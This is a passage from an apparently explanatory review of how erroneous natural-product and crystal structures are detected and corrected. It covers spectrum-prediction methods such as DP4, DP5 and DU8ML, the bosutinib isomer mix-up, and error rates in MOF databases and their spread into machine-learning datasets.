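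Such calculations used to take hours or days for each structure. In *The use of machine learning interatomic potentials for the verification of experimental crystal structures*, Hušák, Fňukal and Čejka (2026) used a faster machine-learning model to check 216,919 entries from the Cambridge database. They excluded metals, charged molecules and disordered crystals, so the check would not have covered the swapped metals either.

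A larger case emerged in 2022, when David Bimler identified about 800 crystallography and chemistry papers that seemed to come from a paper mill, a business that sells authorship of made-up or plagiarised research. The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre (CCDC), which runs the database, linked 992 structures to them. By December 2025, it had retracted 686 of these structures, found no current concerns about 39 and left 267 unresolved (CCDC, 2025). The 992 structures are not necessarily fake, because Bimler claimed that the papers were fabricated, not that the diffraction data were, as the CCDC stresses in its *November 2023 update on our ongoing investigations of structures* (2023). But the CCDC found 36 entries whose measurements were almost identical to those of another entry with a different formula.

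Some carefully faked structures may remain undetected. François-Xavier Coudert, a computational chemist, said in *Crystallography Databases Hunt for Fraudulent Structures* (Singh Chawla, 2023) that the screening had probably caught people who "faked structures but not very cleverly". He doubted that thousands more were left, because a convincing forgery is hard to make. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* cites an analysis of 1,292 chemistry retractions that found fabricated data to be a particular problem in crystallography. This may be partly because deposited measurements make fraud easier to prove there than in most fields.

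### Smaller crystals

A crystal for ordinary X-ray work has to be fairly large, which rules out many natural products. Microcrystal electron diffraction uses a beam of electrons instead. Electrons interact with atoms much more strongly than X-rays do, so a far smaller crystal is enough. Koyama reports that the method can solve structures from nanograms of material that looks like shapeless powder, without anyone deliberately growing crystals. Chemists have used it to determine the absolute configuration of newly discovered natural products. One system deposits the separated parts of crude extracts as tiny droplets and can examine at least 1,200 samples in a session. (Powder diffraction, which some automated laboratories use, also works without a large crystal, but it merges the signals from many small ones.)

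The crystallographer still has to build a model from the pattern and make decisions about atoms, symmetry and disorder. The automated checks also need adapting, because checkCIF was designed for X-ray data from single crystals.

The compound still has to crystallise, even if a very small crystal is enough. In a gut sample or a crude extract, it may be a minor component among thousands and never become pure enough to do so. Koyama expects polar, flexible molecules to be the least likely to crystallise, and many of the compounds gut bacteria make are polar and flexible.

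## Comparing measured spectra with computed ones

Many natural products never crystallise, and chemists have not synthesised most of them. Chemists can still test a proposed structure by calculating the spectrum it should give and comparing that with the measured one. This requires only the published data and a computer. Rychnovsky used this method to challenge the structure of hexacyclinol months before a synthesis confirmed his alternative.

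The comparison usually relies on carbon shifts. For each carbon, chemists subtract the measured shift from the predicted one. They then combine the differences into a single number, often the root-mean-square deviation:

rmsd = √[(1/*N*) Σ (δ_calc − δ_exp)²].

Here *N* is the number of carbons, δ_calc is a predicted shift and δ_exp is the measured one. Squaring gives large errors extra weight. If nine of ten carbons are off by 1 ppm and the tenth by 10 ppm, the rmsd is 3.3 ppm, while the plain average of the errors is 1.9 ppm. A large error at one carbon may show which part of the structure is wrong, or it may mean that a chemist matched a signal to the wrong atom.

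The more accurately a method predicts the shifts of correct structures, the smaller a deviation has to be to raise suspicion. Chemists use three kinds of method. Programs for computer-assisted structure elucidation predict shifts from those of known compounds and also generate candidate structures. Quantum-chemical methods calculate shifts from the behaviour of the electrons. Hybrid methods use machine learning to correct a fast quantum-chemical calculation.

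### Generating the candidates by computer

Structure Elucidator, the program that found the right structure of macahydantoin B, does computer-assisted structure elucidation (CASE). As Elyashberg and colleagues describe, a chemist enters the molecular formula and the NMR data, and the program converts the COSY and HMBC links into a diagram of which atoms must lie close to each other. It also uses each carbon's shift to work out whether that carbon must, may or cannot sit next to an atom such as oxygen or nitrogen.

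The program then assembles every structure that meets these conditions. In a strict run, all the links must span the standard two or three bonds, while a "fuzzy" run allows some to be longer, and the chemist doesn't have to specify which. The program discards structures with unlikely shifts or fragments, removes duplicates and ranks the rest by how well their predicted carbon shifts match the measured ones.

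An ordinary laptop can predict 10,000 to 30,000 shifts per second because the program uses a neural network and a set of additive rules instead of quantum chemistry. For the best 10 to 50 candidates, it also looks up carbons with similar surroundings in a database of measured spectra, which is slower but slightly more accurate. If the top candidates are still close, chemists usually run quantum-chemical calculations on three to six of them.

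The list is complete only for the conditions that went into it, which is why the strict run on dichomitol missed the right structure.

### Samoquasine A and eleven other cases

Chemists took 18 years to settle the structure of samoquasine A, the compound from sugar apple seeds that turned out to be the known alkaloid perlolidine. Elyashberg and colleagues entered the original data from 2000 into the program Structure Elucidator to see how quickly it could have settled the structure.

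They first predicted the carbon shifts for the structure published in 2000, and these differed substantially from the measured shifts. The mismatch cast doubt on the structure but did not identify a better one. The program then checked the HMBC links for contradictions and found none. Yet a strict run produced no structures, so at least one link had to be longer than standard. A fuzzy run took four seconds and generated 182 structures, of which 94 passed the filters. Removing duplicates left 73. Perlolidine ranked first, and the structure that another group had proposed in 2003 ranked 38th.

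Perlolidine fits the data only if one of the links spans four bonds. The program had allowed for a long link because no structure fitted without one, so Elyashberg and colleagues looked for separate evidence for it. They used quantum chemistry to calculate how strongly the two linked nuclei should influence each other. The result was 0.78 hertz, which is small but enough to produce a visible signal.

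Elyashberg and colleagues knew the right answer beforehand, as they did for the other eleven compounds in their reanalysis. The four-second run therefore does not show how often a chemist who didn't know the answer would have found it with the same program. Elyashberg also works for the company that sells the program.

Elyashberg and colleagues write that a quick comparison of predicted and measured shifts marked all twelve published structures as questionable or plainly wrong. But one of them, clionastatin A, was correct. Its average deviations were slightly above the usual range, perhaps because the program's database contained no closely related compounds.

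For palmarumycin B6, a fungal compound, the predicted shift of a single carbon was off by 18.7 ppm, which suggested that the proposed structure was wrong. The program later matched two of the signals to different carbons, which removed much of the deviation and made the wrong structure look plausible again. Elyashberg and colleagues then used quantum chemistry, as they did for two other compounds. The table gives the rmsd of the carbon shifts in ppm.

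| Compound | Correct structure | Published structure | Best of the other candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmarumycin B6 | 1.11 | 1.75 | 2.73 |
| Nocarbenzoxazole G | 2.01 | 8.69 | 2.39 |
| Hetiamacin A | 1.59 | 6.87 | 3.75 |

The correct structure has the lowest value in each row. But the wrong structure of palmarumycin B6 fits its spectrum better than the right structure of nocarbenzoxazole G fits its own, so no single cut-off would separate the right structures in this table from the wrong ones. The calculations for those two compounds used different versions of the method, so their values are not strictly comparable.

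### Calculating shifts with quantum chemistry

Most chemists who calculate NMR shifts use density functional theory (DFT), an approximate form of quantum chemistry that works with the density of a molecule's electrons. Marcarino, Cicetti and colleagues, in *A critical review on the use of DP4+ in the structural elucidation*, set out the usual procedure. Chemists search for the conformations that the molecule can adopt, refine the geometry of each, and calculate its shifts and its energy. The measured spectrum is an average over all the conformations, so they average the calculated shifts too. Conformation *c* gets the weight

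*w*(*c*) = exp(−*E*(*c*)/*RT*) / Σ exp(−*E*/*RT*),

where *E*(*c*) is its energy, *R* is the gas constant, *T* is the temperature and the sum covers all the conformations. Those with the lowest energy count most.

The weights are sensitive to errors in the energies. Suppose a molecule spends equal time in two conformations, but the calculation makes one of them 8 kilojoules per mole too stable. At room temperature, the calculated weights will be about 96% and 4% instead of 50% each. If a carbon's shift differs by 5 ppm between the two conformations, its calculated average will be off by 2.3 ppm. The shifts of stereoisomers often differ by less than that. Marcarino and colleagues report that energy errors below about 4 kilojoules per mole have little effect on the choice between candidates, but larger ones can lead to the wrong structure.

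Hydrogen bonds within a molecule are a common cause of error. Calculations can overestimate how much these bonds stabilise a conformation, especially when the spectrum was recorded in water or methanol. The team behind the review had tested the standard procedure on 40 hyacinthacines, known alkaloids with several hydroxyl groups, and it picked the wrong stereoisomer for 11 of them. They then discarded the calculated energies, repeatedly gave the conformations random weights, and chose the isomer whose computed spectrum most often fit the measured one best. This identified all 40 correctly, but the method has yet to show the same success outside this family of compounds.

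### Correcting a fast calculation with machine learning

Accurate calculations on a large natural product can take days or weeks of computer time. The Denver group's method, DU8ML, starts with a simpler calculation and corrects its typical errors. For example, the uncorrected shifts are off by more than 10 ppm for carbons attached to bromine and by more than 30 ppm for carbons attached to iodine. Novitskiy and Kutateladze labelled the molecular fragments that caused such errors and fitted corrections for them to about 11,000 measured carbon shifts. About 160 kinds of fragment have a correction of 1 ppm or more.

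The corrected shifts had an rmsd of 0.95 ppm on those 11,000 measurements. This is a lenient test because the corrections were fitted to the same data, but the method did about as well on a separate set of correct structures. For correct natural products, the group expects an rmsd from just under 1.0 to 1.5 ppm. Most calculations on alkaloids with about 20 carbons took less than 20 minutes. This speed allowed the group to check nearly 170 alkaloids and to try 21 alternative structures for acanthiline A alone.

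DU8ML can also find errors in the formula. Panaxolide was supposedly a new compound from ginseng leaves collected in the mountains of Vietnam. In Novitskiy and Kutateladze's 2022 overview, the published structure gave an rmsd of 3.10 ppm, mostly because one carbon, which carried a hydroxyl group, was off by more than 10 ppm. Replacing the hydroxyl with bromine reduced the rmsd to 0.83 ppm. The revised structure was that of aplysistatin, which chemists had isolated from a sea hare in 1977 and confirmed by X-ray diffraction. Novitskiy and Kutateladze could not explain how it got into the ginseng.

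The method also has weaknesses. Its corrections come from spectra recorded in chloroform, so other solvents need a further adjustment. Chemists choose the candidates, whereas a CASE program generates them systematically. For some flexible molecules, the group also adjusts the proportions of the conformations to improve the fit. For cyctetryptomycin A, a large bacterial compound, moving one bond reduced the rmsd from 3.70 to 1.91 ppm, and adjusting the proportions reduced it to 1.35 ppm. Most of the improvement came from the new structure. But Marcarino and colleagues warn against adjusting proportions to fit the data, because it can make a wrong isomer match better than the right one.

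### DP4 and the missing candidate

From the rmsd values alone, a chemist cannot tell how strongly the data favour one candidate over another. In 2010 Smith and Goodman, at the University of Cambridge, published DP4, a formula that converts the errors into probabilities. The chemist first rescales the calculated shifts to remove errors that run through the whole spectrum. For each candidate *i*, the formula then multiplies one factor for every signal:

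*L*(*i*) = ∏ [1 − *T*(|*e*| / σ)].

The probability that candidate *i* is correct is its share of the total for all *m* candidates:

*P*(*i*) = *L*(*i*) / [*L*(1) + *L*(2) + … + *L*(*m*)].

The symbols have these meanings:

- *e* is the difference between the rescaled calculated shift and the measured shift of one signal.
- σ is the typical size of such differences for correct structures, with separate values for carbon and hydrogen.
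- *T* is the cumulative *t* distribution, which gives the share of a bell-shaped curve that lies below a given value. A further number, the degrees of freedom, sets how common large errors are.
- ∏ means that the factors for all the signals are multiplied together.

A larger error gives a smaller factor. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 100%, which is justified only if one of the candidates is correct. The formula also treats all the candidates as equally likely at the start.

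Suppose a chemist compares two candidates, A and B, for a molecule with ten carbons, and both are wrong. They fit six of the carbons equally well, so those factors cancel. For each of the other four, A is off by 4 ppm and B by 6 ppm. With σ at 2 ppm and 11 degrees of freedom, an error of 4 ppm gives a factor of 0.0354 and an error of 6 ppm a factor of 0.00604. For those four carbons:

*L*(A) = 0.0354⁴ = 1.57 × 10⁻⁶

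*L*(B) = 0.00604⁴ = 1.33 × 10⁻⁹

*P*(A) = 1.57 × 10⁻⁶ / (1.57 × 10⁻⁶ + 1.33 × 10⁻⁹) = 99.9%.

Suppose the chemist adds the correct structure, C, which fits the same six carbons equally well and is off by only 1 ppm on the other four. Its factor for each of the four is 0.313, so *L*(C) is about 0.01. The probability of A falls from 99.9% to about 0.02%, although A fits the data as well as before. A chemist who looked only at the percentage would have missed the warning in A's four errors of 4 ppm.

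DP4+, which Sarotti's group in Argentina published in 2015, uses more accurate calculations and adds factors for the shifts before rescaling. By the end of 2020, chemists had used it on more than 200 compounds. It still assumes that the right structure is among the candidates. According to Marcarino and colleagues, 70% of the published DP4+ calculations compared only two candidates, and about 90% assumed the constitution was correct and tested only the configuration.

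Littordial F comes from the leaves of a guava species. Its discoverers used DP4+ to choose between two stereoisomers. A year later another group proposed a different ring system and confirmed it by synthesis, so neither candidate was right.

The calculation can also favour the wrong structure when the right one is on the list. Before synthesising cryptoconcatone H, Pilli's group calculated the shifts of all eight possible stereoisomers. DP4+ correctly counted strongly against the published structure, but it gave one alternative a probability of 99.9% and another 0.1%. The group made both, and the natural compound was the one given 0.1%. The average errors in their calculated carbon shifts were 1.0 and 1.3 ppm, and the difference came mainly from parts of the molecule that the two share. DP4+ multiplies the probabilities of the individual errors as if they were independent, so many small differences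 can add up to near certainty.

### Rating a single structure

A reader who doubts one published structure may have no alternative to compare it with. Howarth and Goodman (2022) developed DP5 for this situation in *The DP5 probability, quantification and visualisation of structural uncertainty in single molecules*. The program calculates the carbon shifts of the proposed structure, finds how far each is from the measured shift, and compares these errors with 63,542 known errors from 5,140 molecules. Known errors from carbons in similar surroundings count most, because quantum chemistry is less accurate for some kinds of carbon than for others. The program then estimates how unusual each error is and combines the results so that no single carbon determines the outcome.

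To turn this combined score into a probability, Howarth and Goodman needed examples of wrong structures, so they paired each spectrum with the structures of other molecules that had the same number of carbons. They then compared the scores of true and false pairs, giving most weight to false pairs with errors as small as those of the true ones.

Even a correct structure cannot score more than 72%. The calculated shifts are off by 1.57 ppm on average, so a wrong structure can sometimes match a spectrum just as well. Howarth and Goodman present this ceiling as an advantage because it keeps chemists from claiming more certainty than carbon shifts alone can provide. But the percentage also depends on the false pairs. When chemists publish a wrong structure, it is usually a close relative of the right one, which is harder to detect than an unrelated molecule.

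Howarth and Goodman tested DP5 on 13 published structures that chemists had later revised. It gave 12 of the wrong structures a probability at or near zero. In three cases it also gave the revised structure a low probability, while DP4 strongly favoured one of the two. In one of those cases, somebody had overlooked a peak in the spectrum, and DP4 gave the wrong structure a probability of 100% on the incomplete data. When Howarth and Goodman added the peak, the DP5 probability rose to 21.6% for the right structure and stayed at zero for the wrong one. DP5 failed to reject one wrong structure, and the revised version of that structure has several bromine atoms, whose shifts are hard to calculate.

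The most recent version doesn't use quantum chemistry. Kotlyarov, Howarth and Goodman (2026), in *DP5 without DFT*, trained a neural network to predict a range of likely shifts for each carbon instead of a single value. Calculations that used to take months of processor time now take seconds. In all 24 cases where chemists had revised a structure, the new method, DP5q, scored the revised structure higher than the original. Choosing the structure with the smaller average error gave the right answer in 23 of the 24, so these cases show little advantage for DP5q over that simpler method.

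Stereoisomers are much harder to tell apart. On a standard set of 42 molecules with several possible configurations, DP5q ranked the right configuration first for 25, compared with 19 for DP4 and 16 for the original DP5. Choosing the configuration with the smallest average error was right for 21. DP5q made the wrong choice for about 40% of the molecules, even though the right configuration was always among the candidates. Most errors in the marine survey, and at least half of those in the alkaloid check, concerned configuration.

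### When the check is wrong or disputed

Clavilactone J comes from a mushroom and contains an epoxide, a ring whose configuration is often hard to assign. Its discoverers compared possible stereoisomers using DP4+, which gave one of them a probability of 99.87%, although the hydrogen data alone had disagreed with the carbon data. Novitskiy and Kutateladze then ran DU8ML on the favored structure and on an alternative with the epoxide facing the other way.

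| Deviation from the measured data | Published structure | Revised structure |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon shifts | 1.31 ppm | 1.23 ppm |
| Hydrogen shifts | 0.27 ppm | 0.20 ppm |
| Couplings between hydrogens | 1.2 Hz | 1.14 Hz |

All three measures slightly favoured the alternative, so Novitskiy and Kutateladze revised the structure. But both carbon values lie within the range that DU8ML normally gives for correct structures, and they differ by only 0.08 ppm. The disagreement is a good reason to distrust the 99.87%, though it is much weaker evidence that the revised structure is right. A search found no synthesis or crystal structure that shows which structure is correct.

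Chemistry World's *Controversy surrounds corrected chemical structures* reports that other chemists have disputed the accuracy of some of the Denver group's revisions to unusual structures and reaction mechanisms. The article concludes that chemists need to balance computation with experiment and intuition.

Novitskiy and Kutateladze made revisions of this kind in *Peculiar Reaction Products and Mechanisms Revisited with Machine Learning-Augmented Computational NMR*. They argue that chemists had proposed strange mechanisms to explain products that never formed. The evidence varies from case to case. For one reaction, said to give 24 new sulphur-containing rings, they compared a product's carbon spectrum with the spectrum another chemist had measured for the revised structure. The two matched, so this revision hardly depends on the calculation.

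Another reaction had supposedly given 30 products with an eight-membered ring. The rmsd for the published structure was 10.9 ppm, which makes it very doubtful. Novitskiy and Kutateladze proposed a different ring system that fitted best, and suggested several ways it might have formed, but did not test them in the laboratory. A third revision had even less support. They could not calculate an rmsd because the published spectrum contained extra peaks. Instead, they relied largely on one carbon signal, measured at 6.3 ppm and calculated at 4.7 ppm for their new structure.

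A large deviation between the measured and computed spectra is evidence against the published structure, but it does not favour any particular replacement. A replacement has to fit better than every other possibility, including those nobody has calculated. In their 2022 overview, Novitskiy and Kutateladze accept that computational methods are more reliable for flagging errors than for correcting them, and call their revisions only "the most likely structures". Experiments have supported some of these revisions. For instance, they had reversed the orientation of the epoxide in spirotenuipesine B, a fungal compound, and a Japanese laboratory told them that X-ray diffraction had confirmed the change.

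Some errors come from how chemists apply the theory, not from its accuracy. Marcarino and colleagues found that 36% of the papers that used DP4+ had calculated shifts with methods it wasn't calibrated for. This doesn't always change the result, but in one of their examples, selecting the wrong setting in the spreadsheet reversed the choice between two candidate structures. Some papers contained errors of more than 20 ppm in carbon shifts, which Marcarino and colleagues blame on mislabelled atoms.

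In 2014, Willoughby, Hoye and a colleague published a widely used set of scripts that contained a less visible mistake. The scripts collected each conformation's calculated energy and shifts from separate files and averaged the shifts. They relied on the computer to list both sets of files in the same order. Some operating systems did not, so the same files could give different shifts on different computers. Bhandari Neupane, Neupane and colleagues (2019) discovered the mistake while determining the structures of some compounds from cyanobacteria, and reported it in *Characterization of Leptazolines A–D*.

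Suppose one conformation accounts for 90% of the molecules and has a carbon shift of 70 ppm, while the other accounts for 10% and has a shift of 75 ppm. The correct average is 70.5 ppm, but if the script swaps the weights, the average becomes 74.5 ppm. Both numbers look reasonable, and the program gives no error message. A chemist who repeated the calculation on the same type of computer would have obtained the same wrong answer. Sorting the files before the script reads them solves the problem.

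### How likely a flagged structure is to be wrong

Suppose a method flags 90% of the wrong structures it checks (its sensitivity) and also flags 5% of the correct ones (its false-alarm rate). It is tempting to conclude that a flagged structure has a 90% or 95% chance of being wrong. But that chance also depends on the base rate:

chance that a flagged structure is wrong = (base rate × sensitivity) / [base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate].

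The table applies this to 1,000 published structures.

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong structures | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong structures flagged | 90 | 18 |
| Correct structures | 900 | 980 |
| Correct structures flagged | 45 | 49 |
| Chance that a flagged structure is wrong | 90/135 = 67% | 18/67 = 27% |
| Chance that an unflagged structure is wrong | 10/865 = 1.2% | 2/933 = 0.2% |

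At a base rate of 2%, nearly three out of four flags are false alarms, even though the method is as accurate as it is at 10%. If the base rate were 21%, as in the Denver group's check of alkaloids, a flagged structure would be wrong 83% of the time. The base rate for natural products in general is unknown, so we can't calculate how likely a flagged structure is to be wrong.

The 90% and 5% figures are also only illustrations. Measuring the real rates would require a blind test on right and wrong structures typical of the literature. The published tests come close in some respects, but they use structures that chemists had already revised, or false pairs made from unrelated molecules. Sensitivity probably also varies with the kind of error. For example, a method might detect nearly every wrong ring system but miss many wrong stereocentres.

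Chemists can make a flag more informative by running a second check. If the second method is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, a structure that both methods flag has a 97% chance of being wrong when the base rate of wrong structures is 10%, and an 87% chance when it is 2%. But two calculations that start from the same published shifts are not fully independent. An unreliable table of shifts, like the one for dendrocrepidine F, would probably cause both to flag a correct structure.

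## How wrong structures stay in use after correction

A correction usually appears as a new paper, often by different chemists in a different journal. The original paper still shows the wrong structure, and a reader who finds it may never see the correction. By the time the correction is published, people may have copied the wrong structure into databases, suppliers' catalogues and the data sets that programs learn from, and somebody has to update each copy separately. The Natural Products Atlas, for example, kept structures as first published until its team went looking for corrections. Copying can also introduce new errors, and a supplier can sell the wrong compound under a correct structure.

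### Bosutinib

Bosutinib is a leukaemia drug that blocks Abl, an enzyme that drives the disease. In 2011 Nicholas Levinson, who worked in Steven Boxer's laboratory at Stanford University, was using X-ray diffraction to see how the drug binds to Abl. One of the drug's two chlorine atoms seemed to be missing from the electron-density map, but density can also look weak where part of a molecule moves. That December he noticed the same atom missing from a structure that an Oxford group had deposited in the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures. The entry's title attributed the missing atom to radiation damage. Levinson had bought his bosutinib from LC Laboratories, and the Oxford group had bought its sample from a different company.

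Levinson and Boxer already had a paper in proof. They put it on hold, bought bosutinib from a third company and compared the samples. *Structural and Spectroscopic Analysis of the Kinase Inhibitor Bosutinib* (Levinson and Boxer, 2012) reports that both samples had the expected mass but different hydrogen NMR spectra. Further NMR experiments showed that one ring in the first sample was symmetrical, which it can't be in bosutinib. The drug has chlorines at positions 2 and 4 of that ring and a methoxy group at position 5. The isomer has chlorines at positions 3 and 5, with the methoxy group between them.

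A crystal structure of the genuine drug bound to Abl did not at first confirm where the chlorines were. A chlorine atom and a methoxy group each have 17 electrons, so they look alike at a resolution of 2.4 Å. The team had to repeat the measurement at a wavelength that makes chlorine stand out.

The Oxford sample dated from 2006, so the isomer had been on sale for at least five years (Halford, 2012, *Bosutinib Buyer Beware*). LC Laboratories bought bosutinib from ten vendors and found that eight were supplying the isomer. The count later rose to 14, and LC's parent company eventually published a list of 17 sellers (Richards, *Bogus Isomer Vendors Identified*). Suppliers usually provide a chromatography result to show that a product is pure. Boxer's sample had passed that test: "What we got was pure—just the wrong compound". Of the 16 firms Halford contacted, 11 bought their bosutinib from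 other suppliers, and none of those 11 reported checking it by carbon NMR, which makes the ring's symmetry clear.

The mistake probably began with a wrong starting material. *Synthesis of Bosutinib from 3-Methoxy-4-hydroxybenzoic Acid* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2010) described a new route to the drug, but its NMR data match the isomer. Fei Li, who led the team, told Halford that the team had not characterised one of its starting materials. A laboratory that compared a bottle of the isomer with this published spectrum would have found a match and wrongly concluded that the bottle contained bosutinib.

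The isomer blocks Abl almost as well as bosutinib does, so biologists were unlikely to notice the difference. But *Targeting WEE1*, a later leukaemia study, notes that the isomer blocks two other enzymes, WEE1 and CHK1, more strongly than bosutinib does. The isomer also had a stronger effect than bosutinib on leukaemia cells that lack the abnormal form of Abl. An experimenter could therefore have credited an effect to the wrong enzyme. Pfizer, which was developing bosutinib, said that patients in its trials had received only the genuine drug, because it made its own supply. The damage to laboratory research is harder to estimate. One researcher in Berlin thought his group had probably used the isomer in a published study, and more than 100 papers mentioned bosutinib by then.

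LC Laboratories posted a warning in January 2012 and wrote to its 124 bosutinib customers on 20 February. This was fast but reached only one company's customers, and Boxer knew of no general way to alert researchers except by publishing. The head of LC's parent company told The Scientist that he had seen only one other such mix-up in 32 years, but a Pfizer executive told Halford that they were probably more common than people realise. The executive knew of a researcher who had apparently received the wrong isomer of another Pfizer drug, crizotinib. Neither man had a count, and routine purity tests would miss most cases.

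The published structure of TIC10 was wrong, although the sample was active. With bosutinib, the problem was mislabeled bottles, which correcting the literature on the drug could not have fixed because the published structure was already right.

### Several structures for the same carbon shifts

Chemists sometimes publish a wrong structure when the right one is already in print. They can find such conflicts with NAPROC-13, the database of carbon shifts that exposed the misassigned pyranoxanthones. Sánchez-Martínez, Morán-Pinzón and colleagues (2023), in *Synergistic Combination of NAPROC-13 and NMR 13C DFT Calculations*, used it to revise the structures of nine triterpenoids, which belong to a large family of plant compounds built mostly on 30 carbons. The nine fell into small groups by spectrum, and each group matched a known compound.

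One of the nine came from the roots of *Lantana camara*, a common garden shrub. Its published data put a methyl carbon at 33.2 ppm, although the same methyl appears near 18 ppm in related compounds. A search for its shifts returned two more compounds with very similar spectra, one from a tropical tree and one from a peony. Each of the three had been published with a different carbon skeleton. The team calculated the shifts for each structure and compared them with the measured values. The rmsd was 0.8 ppm for the peony structure, 5.1 for the *Lantana* structure and 4.1 for the tree's. Other chemists had also made the peony compound from a known triterpenoid. All three compounds were probably the same substance, and its correct structure had been published several years before the two wrong ones.

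In another case, the discoverers had presented their compound as the first of its type found in nature. Its carbon shifts matched those of a known compound from a Japanese shrub to within 0.3 ppm. Chemists had published the correct structure of the shrub compound more than 25 years before the 2023 study.

The team also used NAPROC-13 to re-examine two supposedly new compounds whose structures other chemists had already revised. Within minutes, the team identified them as uridine and adenosine, two building blocks of RNA. The published table for the second compound left out a carbon signal at 121 ppm that was visible in the spectrum in the paper's supplement. With that signal included, the data matched adenosine.

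More than 6% of NAPROC-13's entries correct a publication. That figure includes typing mistakes that the database's team noticed while entering data, so it isn't an error rate for natural products. Sánchez-Martínez and colleagues also found compounds whose structures in SciFinder, a widely used chemistry database, differed from those in the original papers. A chemist who looked up only the SciFinder entry would have had no reason to suspect the difference.

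### Metal-organic frameworks

Copying errors are a much larger problem for metal-organic frameworks (MOFs), porous crystals in which organic molecules link metal atoms or clusters. MOFs can absorb gases, so researchers screen thousands of them by computer for uses such as removing carbon dioxide from air. The calculations need every atom in one position, but crystallographers' files often leave out hydrogens or list a disordered group in two places. Programs therefore convert the files into "computation-ready" versions.

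Chung and Lah describe a file that lacked the hydrogens on two water molecules. This left two bare oxygens and implied that yttrium had a charge of 7+, which it cannot reach. The original paper correctly gave 3+. They also describe a case in which a program removed positive ions along with the solvent, which made the zinc appear to be 3+ instead of 2+.

White and colleagues built MOSAEC, a program that looks for such impossible charges by calculating each metal's oxidation state, roughly the charge the atom would have if all its bonds were ionic. In *Alarming structural error rates in MOF databases used in data driven workflows* (2024), they report that it flagged wrong structures with 95% accuracy, based on a check of about 16,000 structures by hand. They then ran it on 14 databases with more than 1.9 million structures, including both real MOFs and hypothetical ones assembled by computer.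 The error rate exceeded 40% in most of the databases. According to Chung and Lah, the team also re-examined the best candidates from eight screening studies and found 52% of them invalid.

The rate depends on the check and the database. CoRE MOF is a widely used collection of real MOFs prepared for computation.

| Collection | Check | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|
| CoRE MOF 2014 | Geometry, by the program MOFChecker | 11.8% |
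| CoRE MOF 2014 | Charges, by MOFChecker | 32.5% |
| CoRE MOF 2019 | Bonding and missing or overlapping atoms, by Chen and Manz | about 25% |
| CoRE MOF 2019 | Severe errors, by automated and manual comparison with the original papers | about 46% |

The first two rows come from *MOFChecker*, whose developers also checked samples of its results by hand. About 2.5% of the structures it passed were wrong, and about 8% of those it rejected were right. The 46% comes from *Identification of Metal–Organic Frameworks for near Practical Energy Limit CO2 Capture* and is the most informative of the four figures because it draws on the papers themselves. None of these figures measures how often chemists misidentify a MOF, because in many of the wrong entries the chemists had reported the right composition and somebody introduced the error when preparing the file.

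Some researchers doubt that oxidation states are a good test. Sriram, Brabson and colleagues (2025), in *An open dataset of gas adsorption in deformable metal-organic frameworks*, kept structures that MOFChecker had flagged in their set of nearly 60 million quantum-chemical calculations, though they also offer a filtered version. They point out that the calculations treat each framework as electrically neutral and let the atoms settle into stable positions. Such calculations may be good enough for a model that learns how forces depend on the positions of atoms, but they don't put back a missing hydrogen, so the result may not describe the material named in the file.

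### From the database into the model

In *LitMOF*, Kim, Kim and Kim (2025) measured how much such errors can change a screening. Their system uses a language model to read the original paper, works out what the repeating unit should contain and compares that with the file. For one dysprosium compound, the paper's formula implied 12 linkers in each unit cell, but the file had 16 because it listed some of them in two positions. The system repaired more than 90% of the hydrogen and bond errors it found, but only a third of the disordered structures. The team checked 1,000 results by hand and judged 988 correct.

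They then screened 4,256 corrected MOFs for capturing carbon dioxide from air, once with the original files and once with the repaired ones. The original files gave 192 promising candidates and the repaired files gave 282, but only 46 were on both lists. The original files therefore produced 146 false hits and missed 236 candidates. Errors would affect a normal screening less, because this one included only structures that had needed repair. The method can make a database match the literature, but it would also copy any mistakes chemists had published.

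Wrong structures can also lead to new wrong structures. Programs create hypothetical MOFs by recombining pieces of known structures, and Gibaldi, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable classification of crystal structure error types using graph attention networks*, report that about 13% of the organic pieces and 51% of the inorganic ones were chemically invalid. Researchers then train machine-learning models on the hypothetical structures. Chung and Lah warn that such a model may learn to treat impossible structures as normal and generate more of them, which could end up in the next model's training data. This is a plausible prediction rather than a measured result. Researchers could test it by training the same model once on the original entries and once on the repaired ones, then comparing both versions with laboratory results.

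Automated checks can inherit errors too. Gibaldi and colleagues trained a model to identify which kind of error a structure contains, and its best versions use oxidation states from MOSAEC. Chung and Lah note that the model therefore shares MOSAEC's blind spots, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

Wrong structures pose a similar risk to programs that learn from natural products' spectra. If the training data pair a genuine spectrum with a wrong structure, the program learns from a false example. If the pair is in the test data, the program scores lower for giving the right structure. Correcting the database later doesn't fix a model already trained on it unless someone retrains the model on the corrected data.

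### Publishing the raw NMR data

An NMR instrument records a fading signal, the free induction decay. Software converts it into a spectrum, and chemists usually reduce the spectrum to a table of shifts. McAlpine and colleagues argue in *The value of universally available raw NMR data* that chemists should publish the original signal, because each step loses information. A table leaves out the shapes of the peaks and often describes a complicated signal only as a "multiplet". Another chemist can reprocess the raw data and look for details that the first one missed. The raw data would also help chemists detect impurities, recognise known compounds and develop new methods.

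The adenosine case supports them, although a printed spectrum was enough to reveal the missing signal. Raw data would be more useful where signals overlap or where it is unclear how the chemists chose the values in their table, as with dendrocrepidine F.

The proposal by McAlpine and colleagues would also create work. Somebody would have to run and pay for the organised storage, single global repository and international coordination it calls for, and chemists would have to prepare their files so that strangers could use them. Somebody would still have to check the data, too. The 70 faked crystal structures went unnoticed at first even though their measurements were on deposit. A repository would not have helped most buyers of bosutinib either, because they had no NMR spectrum of their sample to compare.

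### How long errors last

The known delays before correction vary widely. Chemists corrected macahydantoin B within months, while the two julichromes stayed wrong for fifty years. The bosutinib isomer was on sale for at least five years before anyone identified it. Averaging these delays would make correction look faster than it is, because the average leaves out errors that nobody has found.

Suppose chemists publish 100 wrong structures in one year, and each year after that they find 5% of those that remain. After ten years they will have corrected about 40, with an average delay of about five years. If they continued at the same rate until they had found all 100, the average delay would be 20 years. A survey at the ten-year mark would miss the 60 slowest corrections. In practice, some errors may never be found.

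A better measure would be the share of a given year's wrong structures still uncorrected ten years later, but calculating it would require auditing that year's structures.

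## AI systems that propose structures from spectra

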